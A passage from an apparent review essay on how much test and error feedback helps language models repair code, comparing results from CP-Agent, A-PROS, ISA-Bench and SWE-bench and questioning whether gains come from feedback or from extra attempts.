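*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that solves programming-contest problems. The agent can run short experiments to test an idea, run its finished program on public example tests, and look up lessons from earlier repairs. If the program passes the public tests, the agent generates up to 32 more inputs and has 16 slow but simple programs vote on the right outputs. The table compares the agent with a single program from the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, on 167 problems from LiveCodeBench Pro.

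| Difficulty | Solved by the model alone | Solved with CP-Agent | Gain (points) | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 82 of 97 (84.5%) | 89 (91.8%) | 7.3 | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Medium | 14 of 57 (24.6%) | 18 (31.6%) | 7.0 | 4 of 43 (9%) |
| Hard | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 1 (7.7%) | 0 | 0 of 12 (0%) |

The gains on easy and medium problems are almost equal in percentage points. But if $a_0$ is the share of problems solved before and $a_1$ the share solved afterwards, the share of failures removed is

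$$\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

By this measure, CP-Agent helped about five times as much on easy problems as on medium ones. But the number of problems solved rose by 9% for easy problems and 29% for medium ones, which makes the agent look more useful on medium problems. The share of failures removed is usually the best of the three measures for this comparison, because feedback can only raise the score on problems the model would otherwise fail.

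Even so, a larger share doesn't mean that the feedback was more informative. If the model had an 84.5% chance of solving every easy problem and a 24.6% chance of solving every medium one, a single retry without feedback would fix those same shares of the failures. Real problems vary in difficulty within each group, so a retry would fix fewer, but probably still a larger share of the easy failures. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, a version that reasons less, CP-Agent also generated about nine times as many tokens as a model that writes one program, so some of the gain in the table could come from extra attempts.

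The agent fixed none of the hard problems the model had failed, but there were only 12 of them, so this is weak evidence that it can't fix hard problems. Even if it could fix 9% of hard failures, as it did with medium ones, it would fix none of the 12 about 31% of the time.

The agent also gets less feedback on hard problems. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, it used its testing tools an average of 5.5 times on easy problems, 5.1 on medium and 3.3 on hard. Wang and colleagues explain that on hard problems the agent often uses up its budget looking for an algorithm before it has a program to run. It also can't use the extra tests until its program passes the public ones, which seldom happens on hard problems.

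A second benchmark, ICPC-Eval, gives a fairer comparison because the agent and the model alone could each submit up to five programs per problem, with feedback from the judge after each failure. Of its 118 problems from university programming contests, the Reasoner model solved 40 alone and 51 with CP-Agent. Extra submissions can't explain this gain, but the agent could still run more code between submissions.

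How much CP-Agent helped also depended on the model. On LiveCodeBench Pro, it removed 5% of GPT-4o's failures, 27% of Qwen3-235B's, 31% of DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat's and 16% of the Reasoner's. GPT-4o may have been too weak to use the feedback well. The Reasoner had already solved most of the easy problems, so 55 of its 70 failures were on medium or hard ones. Using a stronger model could also help more than adding the agent. Gemini 3 Pro solved 71.9% of the problems with a single program, while the Reasoner with CP-Agent solved 64.7%.

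### Three rounds of feedback on contest problems

*A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains on problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). In this system, GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program and submits it to Codeforces, a programming-contest site. If the program fails, another model reads the program, the verdict and, where available, the failing test, then suggests a fix. The first model can revise its program up to three times. The table shows the results when DeepSeek-R1 suggests the fixes.

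| Model and problems | Solved at first | Solved after up to three revisions | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, World Finals | 39 of 167 | 90 | 40% |
| GPT-5, Codeforces | 41 of 200 | 82 | 26% |
| GPT-4, World Finals | 15 of 167 | 38 | 15% |
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 19 of 200 | 52 | 18% |

GPT-5 corrected a larger share of its failures on the World Finals problems than on the Codeforces problems, even though the World Finals are among the hardest contests and the Codeforces problems were of intermediate difficulty for human contestants. By first-attempt success rate, the two sets were about equally hard for the models. GPT-5 solved 23% of the World Finals problems and 21% of the Codeforces problems, and GPT-4 solved 9% and 10%.

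Memorisation may be one reason, since the World Finals problems date from 2011 to 2024 and the Codeforces problems are more recent. Tabassum and colleagues argue that memorisation would mainly raise first-attempt scores. But a model that partly remembers a solution might need several attempts to reproduce it, which would make revision look more helpful.

Their results by topic also show that the choice of measure can change a ranking. In GPT-5's best configuration, the number of solved problems rose from 4 to 12 in geometry and from 7 to 17 in dynamic programming, a technique that builds a solution from smaller subproblems. Geometry had the larger relative increase, but revision fixed 25% of the geometry failures, compared with 50% of the dynamic programming failures.

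The design doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. After a failure, the model received another attempt, the verdict, any available details of the failing test, and advice from a second model acting as critic. The study had no condition in which the model made the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. On the Codeforces problems, only 4.6% to 9.6% of the critics' suggestions led directly to an accepted program, so blind retries would need only a fairly low success rate to match them. Testing this would require more randomness than the study used for GPT-4, whose retries might otherwise be nearly identical.

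Tabassum and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on 47 of the Codeforces problems to test the value of conversation history. Both conditions had the same number of attempts, the latest failure and advice from DeepSeek-R1, but only one kept the earlier conversation. GPT-5 solved 19 problems with the history and 14 without it, and GPT-4 solved 12 and 8. Neither difference was significant. They conclude that repeated attempts alone don't explain the gains, but both conditions included feedback, so the experiment can't show how well repeated attempts would have done without feedback.

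They also argue that steady progress over the three rounds suggests learning from earlier failures. With DeepSeek-R1's advice, GPT-5 solved 25 more World Finals problems in the first round of revision, 15 in the second and 11 in the third. Blind retries can easily produce the same shrinking gains, because they tend to solve the easier problems first.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of using a second model, because it didn't test GPT-4 or GPT-5 revising without a critic or critiquing its own code. Results were slightly better with DeepSeek-R1 as the critic than with the other two, but the differences between critics on Codeforces weren't significant. A capable critic might also pass on part of the solution, as the stronger models and human programmers could in Olausson and colleagues' experiments.

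### Programming with unfamiliar instructions

In *Human Resource Machine* and similar games, simple tasks can require long programs. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tested 14 openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five such games. Each game has its own small set of instructions, which the prompt explained. When a program failed, the model received a syntax error, a runtime error or the test results, and could try again up to four times.

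The table combines all 14 models, so each count is of pairings of a model with a task.

| Game | Solved on first attempt | Solved within five | Increase | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MHRD: build circuits from one kind of logic gate | 35 of 112 | 66 | 1.9 times | 40% |
| Human Resource Machine: process items one at a time | 76 of 504 | 154 | 2.0 times | 18% |
| TIS-100: coordinate small programs running in parallel | 6 of 98 | 14 | 2.3 times | 9% |
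| SIC-1: build everything from one subtraction instruction | 10 of 434 | 34 | 3.4 times | 6% |
| BOX-256: draw patterns in the memory that holds the program | 0 of 140 | 0 | none | 0% |

Among the four games that models solved at all, the larger the relative increase, the smaller the share of failures that models later corrected. SIC-1 had the largest relative increase, but models still failed more than 90% of the pairings after five attempts. Models also corrected a smaller share of their failures in games they had solved less often on the first attempt.

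The pattern resembles CP-Agent's and is hard to interpret for the same reason, since blind retries also tend to correct a smaller share of failures on tasks that a model rarely solves. Pola and colleagues did not include a condition with fresh attempts, and they say their totals can't separate the effects of fixing syntax, changing strategy and drawing more samples.

The gains varied greatly between models as well. Gemma-4 31B accounted for 11 of the 24 extra solutions on SIC-1. Phi-4-Reasoning solved none of the *Human Resource Machine* tasks at first and 20 after retries. It probably already had much of the ability it needed, and some of its first replies may have been unusable.

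Depending on the game, 41% to 89% of first attempts on the benchmark failed before a program could run. In 39% of these cases, the model had used up its 4,096-token limit on reasoning and returned no program. In another 11%, it returned a program in the wrong format. A retry that corrects either problem raises the score without necessarily improving the model's solution to the puzzle.

### The size of the fix

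Lin and colleagues grouped the SWE-bench issues by the number of parts in the official fix, a more direct measure of how much code has to change. For Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, being able to run code raised the success rate by 6.5 points on issues with one-part fixes and lowered it by 23.1 points on issues whose fixes had four or more parts.

The second figure is a net loss of three issues out of only 13. Even if execution had changed just three outcomes in this group, all for the worse, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, a quarter of the time. Only 15 of all 100 issues had different outcomes with and without execution, so there are few to divide among the groups. The other two agents did not show this pattern. These results don't support advice to run tests for small fixes and avoid them for large ones.

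The number of parts also doesn't measure how hard a fix is to find. Renaming a function in six files may be trivial, while changing a single condition can require understanding the whole program.

### A sound approach with a wrong detail

These patterns may arise because feedback helps most when the model has the right approach but gets a detail wrong. An error message can point to an invalid instruction or a missed edge case, but it can't easily supply an algorithm.

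CP-Agent's lack of progress on hard problems fits this account. So does Jiang and colleagues' finding that models stopped improving on difficult questions despite good hints. In formal proofs, Li and colleagues' trained model fixed wrong names far more often than failed inequality proofs, which may need a new approach. Olausson and colleagues found that extra drafts help more than extra repairs, which also fits.

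ISA-Bench provides mixed evidence. Feedback removed the largest share of failures in the game MHRD, where 87% of the first attempts that couldn't run had errors in the game's own syntax, such as a reference to a component that didn't exist. An error message can identify such mistakes precisely.

BOX-256 fits the account less well. Pola and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the models' plans and programs separately on a scale from 0 to 3. Both judges gave BOX-256 the largest gap between the two scores. Opus scored the BOX-256 plans 2.83 on average and the programs 0.91. If the plans were that good, feedback on the details should have led to at least a few solutions.

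There are two plausible reasons why it didn't. First, GPT-5.5 gave the same plans only 1.44, so many of them may have been worse than Opus rated them. Second, the models had trouble finishing a program. On a task that required drawing a rectangle, Gemma-4 failed all five times, and the reported error arose when software tried to read its unfinished reasoning as code. The error named an unknown instruction, which is little help to a model that needs to stop reasoning sooner.

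Feedback can sometimes lead to a new approach, however. One Codeforces problem in Tabassum and colleagues' study is to find every possible sum of consecutive entries in a list of 1s, −1s and at most one other number. GPT-4's first program missed some of the sums. With advice from DeepSeek-R1, it next wrote a program that was too slow because it checked every stretch of the list, and eventually one whose running time grows only in proportion to the list's length. When Llama 3.3 was the critic, its advice was to check every stretch, and GPT-4's programs stayed too slow.

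This is a clear change of algorithm rather than a corrected detail. But the critic could suggest the new algorithm, while the judge's message contained only the verdict and sometimes the failing example. This is also only one case, and GPT-5 solved the same problem on its first attempt.

### Errors that reading does not reveal

Another explanation is that feedback helps most when the model can't find the error by reading its own work. This would explain why Lin and colleagues found little overall benefit from running code on SWE-bench issues, which an agent can often solve by reading. It also fits Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy's experiment with regular expressions, where failing examples supplied requirements missing from the descriptions.

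Wang and colleagues ran CP-Agent's extra tests on 117 programs by DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner that had passed the public tests. Of these programs, 51 were wrong, and the extra tests caught 40 of them. A single test chosen at random from each set caught about 38%, and 15 tests caught about 75%, so different tests exposed different errors. The model had presumably missed these errors when it wrote the programs.

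The extra tests also rejected 19 of the 66 correct programs, because the voting programs sometimes agreed on a wrong output. Wang and colleagues then ran the full agent on these 19 cases with and without the extra tests. It solved the same 14 both ways, but recovering from the false rejections took more than five additional steps on average. In one case, it repeatedly compared its formula with a brute-force solution, found no real counterexample and kept the formula. The agent did better here than in many of the experiments with false complaints, probably because it could check whether the rejection was right.

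Detecting more errors didn't raise CP-Agent's score by much, though. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, running finished programs on the public tests raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 73. Allowing short experiments raised it to 74, the extra tests to 77, and lessons from earlier repairs to 81. Most of the gain came with the simplest kind of feedback, although the order in which the researchers added the tools could affect these figures.

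The two explanations are compatible because one concerns finding an error and the other concerns fixing it. Feedback adds little if the model would have found the error anyway. It may also add little if the model can't produce a better solution after learning of the error, as with GPT-4 on Stechly and colleagues' disguised version of Blocksworld.

Because of anchoring, a weak model can do worse with feedback than with fresh attempts. How hard a task is for the model therefore seems to predict the value of feedback better than the length of the program or the size of the fix. But none of these three contest and game studies measured how much the same number of blind retries would have achieved at each level of difficulty.
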